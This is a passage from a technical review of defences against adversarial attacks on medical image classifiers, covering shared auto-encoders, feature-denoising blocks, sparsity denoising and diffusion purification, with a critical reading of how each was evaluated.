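The results support comparing features late in the network, as Xue and colleagues do. How late the final convolutional layer comes depends on the architecture. In a ResNet-18, only averaging and one linear layer follow it, so little can amplify the remaining noise. In VGG-16, which they also used, three layers normally follow it, with non-linear steps between them, and the neighbour loss does not constrain how those layers transform a small difference in features.

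## The auto-encoder built into the classifier, and its test on skin and chest images

Xue and colleagues combined the neighbour loss, which compares features at the last convolutional layer, with a second training penalty on earlier layers. Those earlier layers also serve as the encoder of a denoising auto-encoder, so the same filters help diagnose an image and rebuild it without noise.

### One encoder with two outputs

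A separate denoiser in front of the classifier also changes fine detail in healthy parts of an image, and the classifier can amplify these changes just as it amplifies adversarial noise. Xue and colleagues saw this lead to wrong diagnoses in their experiments. Dong and colleagues warn that pre-processing is more likely to erase something important from a medical image than from an everyday photograph, because the regions that decide a diagnosis often cover only a few pixels.

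With a built-in auto-encoder, the mole photograph x enters the classifier unaltered. The low-to-middle convolutional layers, e, turn it into a stack of feature grids, e(x), which feeds two branches. In one, the remaining layers of the classifier compute the diagnosis. In the other, a decoder, d, computes a rebuilt photograph, x̂ = d(e(x)), which never goes back into the classifier.

The noisy copy x′ that the neighbour loss uses also trains the auto-encoder. At each step, the program compares the rebuilt versions of both images with the clean original. Written with squared distances, the reconstruction loss is

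$$L_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\left\|\hat{x}_i - x_i\right\|^2 + \left\|\hat{x}'_i - x_i\right\|^2\right)$$

The first term rewards copying a clean image accurately. The second is the usual loss of a denoising auto-encoder.

The total loss is L = L_c + λₙLₙ + λₐLₐ, where L_c is the classification loss, Lₙ the neighbour loss and Lₐ the reconstruction loss. All three train the shared layers. Only the reconstruction loss trains the decoder. The other two also train the later layers of the classifier, which the reconstruction loss does not directly affect.

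The diagnosis does not use the decoder, so a hospital could delete it after training. That would leave an ordinary ResNet-18 with different parameters, which takes no longer to run than an undefended one.

How much the shared layers compress the image depends on where the decoder branches off. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, the first of ResNet-18's four main stages outputs 200,704 numbers, the second 100,352 and the third 50,176. A decoder attached after the first stage would therefore have no bottleneck, and one attached after the second would have a code two-thirds the size of the image. Neither position would force the network to discard much, so any denoising would have to come mostly from training on noisy copies.

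### Whether the denoising reaches the diagnosis

Xue and colleagues argue that an auto-encoder removes noise mainly in its encoder, by projecting the image into a lower-dimensional space, and that a classifier sharing the encoder should "naturally" gain the same ability. But the decoder can also remove noise, and the diagnosis does not use the decoder's output.

Suppose the shared layers compute two features of the mole photograph, and noise changes the first from 2.0 to 2.1 and the second from 1.0 to 3.0. A decoder that uses only the first feature can still rebuild the photograph almost perfectly, so the reconstruction loss stays low. But the later layers of the classifier may rely on the second feature and get the diagnosis wrong. Training even encourages the decoder to ignore the features that noise disturbs most, because it then rebuilds noisy images better. The classification and neighbour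 losses discourage the classifier from relying on such features, but only for random noise.

Reconstruction also rewards the shared layers for keeping detail that the diagnosis does not need, such as the exact shade of the surrounding skin. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, worked out the consequences for a linear network. Its encoder V reduces each image to K numbers, from which W predicts the label and Z rebuilds the image. With all images in a matrix X and their labels in Y, the loss is

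$$\left\|W^\top V^\top X - Y\right\|^2 + \lambda\left\|Z^\top V^\top X - X\right\|^2$$

This has the same structure as L_c + λₐLₐ. When λ is close to zero, the best encoder keeps the directions that predict the label. As λ grows, it shifts towards keeping the K directions in which the pixels vary most. The choice of λ matters unless the two sets of directions coincide, and Balestriero and LeCun found that in practice they never do.

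They then tested how much the mismatch matters on TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs. A ResNet-9 given only the directions that account for 90% of the pixel variance reached 45% test accuracy. Another given only low-variance directions, which account for 20% of the variance, reached 55%. The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew with resolution and with finer distinctions between classes. Dermoscopic photographs have fairly plain backgrounds, but the differences between a mole and a melanoma can be subtle, so the size of the mismatch in skin images is hard to predict from these results.

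Adding noise does not fix this in the linear case. Balestriero and LeCun proved that a linear auto-encoder trained on images with Gaussian noise gives a classifier exactly the same predictions as one trained without noise, whatever the task. Independent noise of equal strength in every pixel adds the same variance in every direction, so the ranking of directions stays the same and the encoder keeps the same K directions. Since only the variance matters, the result should also cover the uniform noise that Xue and colleagues used. Hiding patches of the image changes the ranking, and it improved the match between the two tasks on CIFAR-100 but worsened it on some simpler images. The proof concerns only how useful the features are for classifying clean images, and it does not cover robustness or non-linear networks.

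Favouring high-variance directions could make a classifier more robust. If moles differ greatly in a feature such as overall darkness, a change of one level per pixel is small compared with the ordinary differences between them. In a direction where moles hardly differ, the same change could move a photograph well outside the normal range. The reconstruction loss may therefore make the classifier more robust but less accurate on clean images.

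However, a network with enough capacity can avoid this trade-off. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of ResNet-34 auto-encoders on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, one only to rebuild images and the other also to classify them. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The two tasks can therefore share an encoder without reducing clean accuracy. But if the features used for classification hardly affect the reconstruction error, the defence is weaker, because the reconstruction loss can't do much to keep noise out of those features.

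Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue for sharing a network between tasks in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They proved that attacking several tasks at once gets harder as the number of tasks grows. The changes that would harm one task partly cancel those that would harm another, so with M unrelated tasks the average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. With two tasks it would be about 71% as long as with one. But a fraudster who only wants a false diagnosis can ignore the decoder and follow the gradient of the diagnosis alone.

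Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on a single task, using street scenes and photographs of rooms. Training on a second task made attacked networks up to 6 percentage points more accurate at outlining objects, and reduced errors on other attacked tasks by up to 23%. The tasks included reconstructing images, estimating depth and outlining objects, which need a value for every pixel rather than one diagnosis per image.

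### Shared encoders tested on handwritten digits

Two experiments on MNIST tested almost the same design under white-box attack. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, trained a network with a shared encoder on a classification loss plus λ times a reconstruction loss. The table shows its robust accuracy:

| Attack and budget | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
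|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 20 levels | 63.7% | 69.1% | 72.5% |
| FGSM, 50 levels | 9.3% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| PGD, 20 levels | 28.8% | 36.5% | 39.9% |
| PGD, 50 levels | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The reconstruction loss helped against every attack, but at 50 levels PGD still fooled the network on almost every digit. Raising λ above 4 reduced robustness overall, which Kim and colleagues attribute to training giving too little priority to classification.

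Kim and colleagues also put a separate auto-encoder in front of a classifier and attacked the two as one system. Under PGD with a budget of 20 levels, this raised accuracy from 30.6% to 71.2%, a much larger gain than sharing the encoder gave. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, and Kim and colleagues concede that smaller gradients may explain part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, the separate auto-encoder raised accuracy only from 2.6% to 5.1% with a budget of 5 levels.

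The closest published relative of Xue's design is SOAP, by Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*. On MNIST, it trains a classifier and a decoder on top of one encoder, with Gaussian noise added to the digits. When a new image arrives, SOAP normally adjusts the pixels to lower the reconstruction loss before classifying it. Shi, Holtz and Mishne also report results with this adjustment turned off, which leaves only the effect of the training. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one:

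| | Fully connected, undefended | Fully connected, shared encoder | Convolutional, undefended | Convolutional, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| FGSM, transfer | 25.5% | 78.5% | 49.3% | 97.4% |
| FGSM, white-box | 16.9% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 65.4% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

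FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 76.5 levels. In the transfer attack, the attacker started with 150 digits, used the target model's predictions as labels, and trained a substitute model of the same type.

The convolutional network with the shared encoder resisted the transfer attack almost completely, but the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it on more than 99% of digits, and PGD on nearly three-quarters. Shi, Holtz and Mishne did not test a network trained on the same noise without a decoder, so part of the improvement may come from training on noisy digits rather than from the decoder.

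*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) criticises SOAP's evaluation because FGSM often did more harm than PGD, a common warning sign of a weak attack. This pattern appears in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results with the pixel adjustment turned on, but in the table's MNIST results, PGD did more harm in every column.

### The skin and chest experiment

Xue and colleagues took their skin photographs from the ISIC 2018 challenge, which has seven diagnostic classes. They kept the four classes with more than 500 images: melanoma, naevus (the ordinary mole), basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis. To keep moles from dominating the data, they randomly selected 1,500 of the 6,705 naevus photographs and used all the images in the other three classes. They split these into training and test sets at a ratio of about 5 to 1. Going by the class counts in HAM10000,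 they had about 4,200 photographs, roughly 700 of them for testing. They randomly divided the chest X-rays, which had three classes, into 21,000 for training and 6,000 for testing.

They trained each network with a batch size of 64 and an initial learning rate of 0.01. The attacks were FGSM and iterated FGSM, with budgets of 4 and 8 (apparently in levels), and the Carlini-Wagner attack with 1,000 iterations. Most of the tests were black-box. Unless they state otherwise, they computed the noise on a substitute model, a ResNet-18.

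The main series of tests used a ResNet-18 as the target on the skin photographs. Xue and colleagues first added each component to the classifier separately:

- With the neighbour loss alone, the classifier was more accurate than the undefended one under the different attacks and budgets, and a larger λₙ made it more robust. They settled on λₙ = 1 to protect clean accuracy.
- With the built-in auto-encoder alone, the classifier was again more accurate than the undefended one under attack. They settled on λₐ = 10, because a weight of 100 lowered clean accuracy.

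The two weights do not show which component mattered more, because the losses measure different things on different scales. Robust accuracy was higher with both components than with either one alone. The chest X-rays gave similar results.

A plausible reason the two losses work well together is that each addresses a weakness of the other. The neighbour loss acts on the features at the end of the convolutional layers, so it limits how much random noise can affect the diagnosis at that point, even through features the decoder ignores. The reconstruction loss makes it harder for the network to satisfy the neighbour loss by erasing the differences between images, because the shared layers must keep enough information to rebuild each one.

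In a second test, Xue and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16, which also became more robust. They then put two existing denoisers, MagNet's reformer and HGD, in front of classifiers trained with the neighbour loss, the built-in auto-encoder or both. Every combination did better than the denoiser with an ordinary classifier, possibly because the denoiser leaves some noise behind and the new training helps the classifier tolerate it. An attack on the denoiser and classifier as a single system, like the one that broke HGD, would be a harder test.

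The experiment had no separate validation set, so Xue and colleagues apparently chose the two weights using the same test images on which they report the results. They had few settings to choose from, so this probably inflated the figures only slightly. A potentially larger problem is that they may have tested the classifiers on altered training images, which would make the robust accuracies too high. Their description of the evaluation says they generated two adversarial examples for each "training sample", though this could refer to the attacked training images that HGD needs.

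Small differences may also be due to chance. An accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points on about 700 test photographs, and 1.3 points on 6,000 X-rays. Neither margin includes the variation between training runs, and Xue and colleagues do not mention repeating any run from a different random start. They call the improvements significant but describe no statistical test.

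### The baseline and the choice of attack

The gains on ResNet-18 depend heavily on which undefended network served as the baseline, and the description of the experiment doesn't specify this. If the baseline was the same ResNet-18 that produced the adversarial noise, it faced a white-box attack, while the defended networks faced only a transfer attack. The difference between the two attacks was 38 percentage points for Finlayson's undefended skin classifier. In a comparison like that, retraining the classifier without any defence would appear to improve it by the same amount.

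A second undefended ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, would have been a fair baseline. The VGG-16 test comes closer to one. If the noise came from a ResNet-18, as it did by default, both the defended and the undefended VGG-16 faced a transfer attack, so the improvement on VGG-16 is the better evidence that the method helps. It doesn't show how much the two new losses contributed, because Xue and colleagues did not report results for a network trained on noisy images without those losses.

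The Carlini-Wagner attack is a weak test when transferred, because it keeps the change as small as possible and so leaves the altered image just across the substitute model's decision boundary. Another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, and the image may still be on the correct side of it. An attacker can set a wider margin, but Xue and colleagues do not mention one. Iterated FGSM can also transfer poorly, as Bortsova's results with PGD showed.

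Xue and colleagues consider black-box attacks more realistic, and define them as attacks by someone who can observe the network's outputs for chosen inputs. Such an attacker could do more than transfer noise from a fixed ResNet-18. They could, for example, train a substitute on the target's outputs, as in the SOAP experiment, or estimate gradients from those outputs.

An attacker who had read Xue and colleagues' paper could also train a substitute with the same three losses, using only similar images and without the hospital's parameters or access to its system. Carlini and Wagner had broken MagNet in much the same way. Xue and colleagues do not report an attack of this kind or discuss any results from a white-box attack on the defended classifier. A white-box attack would have been easy to run because standard PGD needs no adapting to this defence.

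Xue and colleagues also report no tests on natural noise, although they claim that the method makes late features invariant to "general noises". All the results they report are for adversarial attacks, which their introduction presents as one way to assess how a diagnostic system copes with noise and changing conditions. They could have measured accuracy on blurred or compressed images, or at least on images with the uniform noise used in training. The method probably helps with that uniform noise, because the network trains on it directly. It is much less certain to help with blur or JPEG compression, which change neighbouring pixels together.

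### Later work on the same idea

No published study appears to have replicated the skin and chest results. Dong and colleagues classify the method as feature enhancement in their survey, but their benchmark covers only adversarial training.

Abd El-Aziz, El-Khoribi and Khalifa (2024), in *RDMAA*, developed a related defence for lung X-rays, microscope images of leukaemia and MRI scans of brain tumours. They first train an auto-encoder to rebuild images, including ones altered by FGSM and PGD. They then initialise a classifier with the encoder's parameters and train it to diagnose cancer. This second stage does not require the encoder to keep removing noise, whereas the joint loss of Xue and colleagues rewards denoising until the end of training.

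Abd El-Aziz and colleagues report that attacks reduced accuracy on lung X-rays to 35% and 40%, and that their defence achieved a "maximum absolute increase" of 88% and 83%. Accuracy cannot rise by 88 percentage points from 35%, so these numbers must be the accuracies reached with the defence. They also report that the defence outperformed adversarial training. However, the auto-encoder was trained on FGSM and PGD images and tested against the same two attacks, so the results are weak evidence that an encoder trained only on random noise would work.

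## Denoising operations inside the network's layers

A reconstruction loss trains the encoder to discard noise but does not guarantee that it will. Another approach builds denoising into the network as a calculation applied to every image's features, both in training and at diagnosis. Xie, Wu and colleagues did this for everyday photographs by averaging features across the image (*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, 2018). Shi and colleagues did it for chest X-rays and retinal photographs by subtracting an average from each feature and setting negative results to zero.

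### Noise in the feature maps

A feature map is the grid of outputs from one filter. Xie and colleagues compared the feature maps of clean and attacked photographs in the middle layers of a ResNet-50. The map they show for a clean photograph of a digital clock is active mainly in informative areas. After a PGD attack with a budget of 16 levels, the photograph looked almost the same, but the map became active all over, including in areas with no relevant content, and the network classified the photograph as a space heater.

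These maps are a visual counterpart of the error amplification that Liao and colleagues measured. Xie and colleagues did not measure the noise, explaining that noise levels are hard to compare between networks because adding a denoising step and retraining changes the size of all the features.

### The denoising block

Their remedy is a block that can follow any layer. Its main part is a filter called non-local means. Let xᵢ be the list of features at position i in the grid. The filter replaces it with a weighted average over all positions j:

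$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight f is large when the features at the two positions are similar, and in the best-performing version C(x) makes the weights add up to one. In the mole photograph, this operation would average a patch of clear skin mostly with other clear skin, and the ragged border mostly with other parts of the border, whereas an ordinary blur would mix skin and border where they meet.

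Averaging similar positions cancels much of the random noise, but if an attacker shifts all their values in the same direction, the average shifts just as far.

The block then adds the filtered features to the original ones:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

W is a 1 × 1 convolution, which recombines the features at each position without using neighbouring positions. A residual connection then adds back the input, which preserves details that the filter would smooth away but also preserves the noise. Even if the filter worked perfectly and W left the filter's output unchanged, the sum would contain twice the signal and the same noise, so the noise would only halve relative to the signal. Training sets W and therefore the balance between removing noise and keeping detail.

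Removing the 1 × 1 convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and removing the residual connection prevented the network from training.

### What the block adds to adversarial training

Xie and colleagues put four blocks into a ResNet-152 and trained the whole network on adversarial images only, which they made with 30 steps of PGD at a budget of 16 levels. Training even the version without blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. The table compares the two adversarially trained networks on ImageNet:

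| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps | Five black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| With denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% | 46.4% |

The blocks added about 3 percentage points in every column, but most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. The PGD attack was defence-aware because it followed the gradient through the blocks, and increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 steps made it only slightly more effective. This is reassuring because logit pairing, an earlier defence, collapsed when the attack had more steps. However, the PGD attacks were targeted, which makes them easier to withstand than untargeted ones.

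The black-box test used the five best attacks from the 2017 contest at a budget of 32 levels, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The 2017 winner, HGD, scored 0.04%. A network with denoising blocks throughout, on a different backbone, won the 2018 contest, scoring 50.6% against 48 unknown attacks, while the runner-up scored 40.8%.

To check whether the gain came from the extra parameters, Xie and colleagues tested a "null" block with the 1 × 1 convolution and the residual connection but no filter. Under white-box attack, every kind of filter did better than the null block, even a plain average over 3 × 3 positions. Under the black-box attacks, only the non-local filters clearly did better. The filtering itself therefore seems to help by a few points.

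When Xie and colleagues trained the networks on clean images instead, the blocks did not significantly change clean accuracy. They do not report how those networks performed under attack, so their experiments do not show whether the blocks protect a network without adversarial training.

Later tests also don't separate the effect of the denoising blocks from that of adversarial training. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared eight ImageNet models and found that the model from Xie and colleagues was the most accurate under white-box attack. It attributes this to adversarial training, but it did not test the same network without the blocks. Two defences that randomly alter the image usually did better against attacks that query the model. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that its new transfer attack was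 less effective against the denoising network, and adversarial training may again be the reason.

In medicine, *Non-Local Context Encoder* (2019) added non-local modules to networks that outline lungs and skin lesions, and reported that these networks withstood attacks better than other leading segmentation methods. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022) tried a related idea on classifiers, without using adversarial training. It added a block that uses soft attention, which gives more weight to some positions than to others.

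The block made a ResNet-50 more robust on skin and retinal photographs but not on chest X-rays. In a second architecture, InceptionResNetV2, it made little difference on skin and retinal photographs and made the X-ray classifier considerably easier to attack.

The X-ray results for ResNet-50 are also hard to believe. At the largest budget, 0.32, the classifiers with and without attention both kept an accuracy of 80.5%. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that budget is about 82 levels on the 0–255 scale. Finlayson's PGD attack had reduced an undefended X-ray classifier to 0% accuracy. The attack on ResNet-50 was probably failing, or the budget was on a different scale.

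### Sparsity denoising

Xie and colleagues attribute the noise in the features to the attack, while Shi and colleagues suggest that much of it is present before the attack. They think the network learns during training to respond to image detail that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and an attacker then magnifies those responses. In support, they found that smoothing the images before training reduced the distance between the features of clean and attacked images. But smoothing would make a network less sensitive to fine detail whether or not that detail was useful.

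*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) challenges the idea that such detail is irrelevant. The experiment alters medical images so that one classifier assigns each a randomly chosen wrong class, then trains a second classifier on the altered images, using those wrong classes as labels. The labels look wrong to a person, so if the second classifier does well on ordinary test images, it must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack inserted, and those patterns must help with real diagnoses. The paper reports useful patterns of this kind in five types of medical image. Some of what Shi and colleagues remove as noise may therefore be useful to the classifier.

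Their method has two steps, which follow the activation function (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) throughout the network. The first compares an image with the others in its batch, the group of images that the network processes together. Let aₖ be the activation for image k at one position in one feature map, and ā the average at that position over all the images in the batch. The step computes

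$$b_k = \max\left(a_k - \gamma\,\bar{a},\; 0\right)$$

where γ sets how much to subtract. Suppose a batch of four images has activations of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 3.4. The average is 1.0, so with γ = 1 they become 0, 0, 0 and 2.4.

The second step does the same within a single image, using the average over all positions in that image's feature map. If the fourth image's map is now 2.4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.6, and the map becomes 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.

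The formula comes from a standard trade-off between staying close to the original value and keeping the result small. For an activation a and a threshold t, both at least zero, ½(a − b)² + t|b| is smallest when b = max(a − t, 0). Penalties like t|b| produce many exact zeros, hence the name "sparsity denoising".

In the same example, if an attack raises the first image's activation from 0.2 to 0.6, the average rises to 1.1 and the first step still outputs 0 for that image. If the attack raises the fourth image's activation from 3.4 to 3.8, the output rises from 2.4 to 2.7, so three-quarters of the change remains. The method therefore suppresses weak false activations but gives little protection where the network already responds strongly.

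### Results on chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Shi and colleagues took 11,624 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, labelled normal or abnormal, and kept 1,344 for testing. Each classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For comparison, they built classifiers with median filters or non-local filters inside the network, as Xie and colleagues had done. The white-box attack was PGD-20 with a budget of one level. The transfer attack used PGD-20 on an undefended ResNet-101, with a budget of two levels.

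| Chest X-ray classifier | Clean | White-box, ε = 1 | Transfer, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.76% | 0% | 55.02% |
| Median filters | 91.28% | 0% | 65.35% |
| Non-local filters | 92.21% | 0% | 61.37% |
| Sparsity denoising | 91.94% | 45.68% | 82.36% |
| Adversarial training | 92.12% | 80.90% | 91.40% |
| Adversarial training, non-local filters | 91.78% | 82.14% | 91.33% |
| Adversarial training, sparsity denoising | 92.96% | 87.20% | 92.54% |

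The non-local filters gave no protection against the white-box attack without adversarial training. This answers the question Xie and colleagues left open, at least for these X-rays. With adversarial training, the filters added 1.2 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2 points on 1,344 images, while sparsity denoising added 6.3 points.

The combined classifier used sparsity denoising with γ = 0.1 instead of 1, so it subtracted only a tenth of each average. Its success is therefore not strong evidence for the full-strength version.

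The second test used retinal photographs from a study of age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a disease that damages central vision. The classifiers had to decide whether an eye had it:

| Retinal classifier | Clean | White-box, ε = 1 | Transfer, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.20% | 0% | 40.71% |
| Sparsity denoising | 84.84% | 28.92% | 46.57% |
| Adversarial training | 82.19% | 37.44% | 71.98% |
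| Both | 81.93% | 48.66% | 74.97% |

Under the white-box attack, all four classifiers scored lower than a program that always answered "AMD". That program would score 67%, because 8,852 of the 13,166 test photographs showed AMD, and no attack could change its answer. On X-rays, sparsity denoising alone also did worse than a constant answer, since always giving the more common of two labels scores at least 50%. A constant answer is useless as a diagnosis, so classifiers that score below it are far from reliable under attack.

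### Signs of gradient masking

Sparsity denoising is the only defence in the X-ray table that resisted the white-box attack without adversarial training, but the 45.68% may overstate its robustness because the method could hide harmful changes from PGD. In the four-image example, the first image's activation of 0.2 is set to 0, and the output stays at 0 until the activation exceeds about 1.27. Below that value, the gradient through this activation is zero, so PGD cannot detect that a larger increase would have an effect. ReLU creates flat regions in ordinary networks too, by setting negative values to zero, but here the flat region also covers activations below the average.

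An earlier defence, k-winners-take-all, went further and kept only the k largest activations in each layer. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the inventors of k-winners-take-all meant it to mask gradients. Its output jumps when an activation enters or leaves the top k. Sparsity denoising has no such jumps, so any gradient masking it causes should be milder.

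The transfer attack did less harm than the white-box attack even with twice the budget, so one of the usual signs of gradient masking is absent. The gradients were also good enough for PGD to halve the classifier's accuracy. This is weak evidence against masking, though, because the transfer attack came from a network without the defence. A query attack on the defended classifier would be a better check. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found evidence of masking in two other defences this way, when query attacks did more harm than AutoAttack.

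Shi and colleagues note that accuracy may rise at larger budgets but do not say for which classifiers. They limited their white-box tests to changes of at most one level because specialists noticed most changes of two levels, so the results do not show whether accuracy eventually falls to zero. It should, because an attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterated attack with no limit on the change, and treats this as a sign of masking.

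Twenty steps of PGD are a modest test for a defence with flat regions, where the gradient is zero. A stronger attack would use more steps and many starting points, and would replace the zero gradients with a smooth approximation. This could greatly reduce the 45.68% robust accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced another defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% after dealing with its gradient masking. No independent test of sparsity denoising appears to exist, so the 45.68% is best read as an upper limit.

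### Dependence on the other images in the batch

When Shi and colleagues tested the two steps separately on X-rays, the first step provided most of the protection against both white-box and transfer attacks. This step also needs other images, because it subtracts γ times the batch average from each activation. If a clinic submits one X-ray at a time, the average is the activation itself. With γ = 1, every feature then becomes zero and every patient gets the same diagnosis. With γ = 0.1, the step only shrinks every activation by 10%, which removes no noise.

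In a larger batch, a patient's diagnosis can depend on the other patients' images. In the example, the third image's activation of 0.3 becomes 0 because the fourth image's 3.4 raises the average. If the fourth image had an activation of 0.2, the average would be 0.2 and the third image would keep 0.1. A batch of images from very ill patients could raise the averages for signs of disease and so weaken those signs in every image. Someone who can submit several images could try to cause this deliberately.

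This dependence also complicates the robustness tests. Attacking a whole batch at once changes the averages at every step, but a real fraudster would control only one image and might not know the others. Noise computed in one batch may also fail in another. Shi and colleagues do not say how they grouped the images during the attacks, so it is unclear which situation their results represent.

They acknowledge that testing images one by one requires additional images or a "dictionary" and takes more time. They leave it to future research to explain why the first step succeeds. A simpler solution would be to compute the averages once from the training images and store them. Each X-ray would then get the same diagnosis whatever else the clinic submitted, but the network might need retraining, and the stored averages might not protect it as well.

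### Later methods that suppress activations

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that uses stored averages. The training images are passed through a trained network once to record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map. The network then replaces any activation within ασ of the mean with μ and leaves the rest unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

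The method did little for a network without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with α = 0.35, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a strong version of PGD from 49.1% to 56.4% at one level and from 4.9% to 14.5% at two levels. At four levels, accuracy was nearly zero with or without the method. Amini and colleagues therefore recommend it only for adversarially trained networks, where it raised the accuracy of a leading ImageNet model under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 62.1%.

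They acknowledge that the method masks gradients, and they ran two of the tests that sparsity denoising lacks. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy under a query attack from 57.4% to 61.5%. Under an attack designed to avoid the blocked activations, accuracy was 55.3% with the method and 51.6% without it. Some of the gain therefore seems real. These tests do not apply directly to sparsity denoising, which removes everything below its threshold and shrinks what remains.

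Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compared newer modules of this kind, all on adversarially trained networks, but did not retest Xie's blocks or Shi's method. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels. CIFS suppresses whole feature maps that seem easy to attack, and A3, the new method, scales activations down without removing them:

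| | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CIFS | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 58.7% | 47.3% |

CIFS appears to improve on adversarial training alone by 2 points under PGD-20, but it does slightly worse under AutoAttack. A3's gain shrinks from almost 10 points under PGD-20 to 3 under AutoAttack. Shi and colleagues tested only with PGD-20 and FGSM, so the 6.3-point gain from adding sparsity denoising to adversarial training on X-rays could also shrink under AutoAttack.

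## Adding noise to an image and then removing it

The denoisers described so far work directly on the attacked image. A newer kind of purification method first adds random noise much stronger than the attacker's, to mask the adversarial pattern, and then removes both together. The classifier stays unchanged, as it does with a one-pass auto-encoder.

### Diffusion purification

The best-known version uses a diffusion model, which normally starts from pure noise and ends with a picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used only the last part of that process. Their method, DiffPure, first takes the attacked image forward to step t:

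$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x_{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\eta$$

Here η is Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 to almost 0 over the full process, which typically has 1,000 steps. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stopped adding noise a tenth of the way through. At that point, the usual schedule leaves the image with about 95% of its contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels, compared with an attack budget of 8 levels.

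The reverse process returns to step 0 one step at a time. Nie and colleagues write it as a continuous equation, but the stepwise form is easier to read:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\; n_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The network n_θ estimates the noise in xₜ, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate. Each factor αₜ is slightly below 1, and ᾱₜ is the product of these factors up to step t. The last term adds a small amount of new random noise, z, so purifying the same image twice gives two different results.

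Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the overall distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but the theorem does not show how much noise is enough. In the linear classifier, a one-level attack on the mole photograph shifts the score by 150,528a, while random noise of 41 levels typically shifts it by only about 16,000a. The noise hides the attack pattern from the eye, but most of the pattern's effect on that image's score survives. The denoiser has to remove the pattern by treating it as part of the noise.

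### How much noise to add

More noise disrupts more of the attack and also erases more of the image. Nie and colleagues derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\; C_1 + \gamma\, C_2$$

Here, δ is the adversarial noise, γ grows with the amount of added noise, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on that amount. The limit is lowest when γ is zero and the method does nothing, so it accounts for the harm purification can do but not the benefit.

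In the CIFAR-10 experiments, running the forward process for 10% of its length instead of 7.5% raised robust accuracy under one attack from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. With much more noise, robust accuracy also fell, because the classifier could no longer recognise the purified images. The best setting was between 7.5% and 15%, depending on the type of attack.

The reverse process cannot recover detail that the noise has erased, so it fills in plausible detail learned from its training images. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, measured the structural similarity between ImageNet photographs and their purified versions, where 1 means identical. DiffPure scored 0.73, while a purifier they trained directly to restore attacked images scored 0.93. They argue that diffusion models push an unfamiliar image towards the nearest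 training images. A purifier trained mostly on common moles might therefore make a rare lesion look ordinary, although neither study tested medical images.

### Why the first tests overestimated the protection

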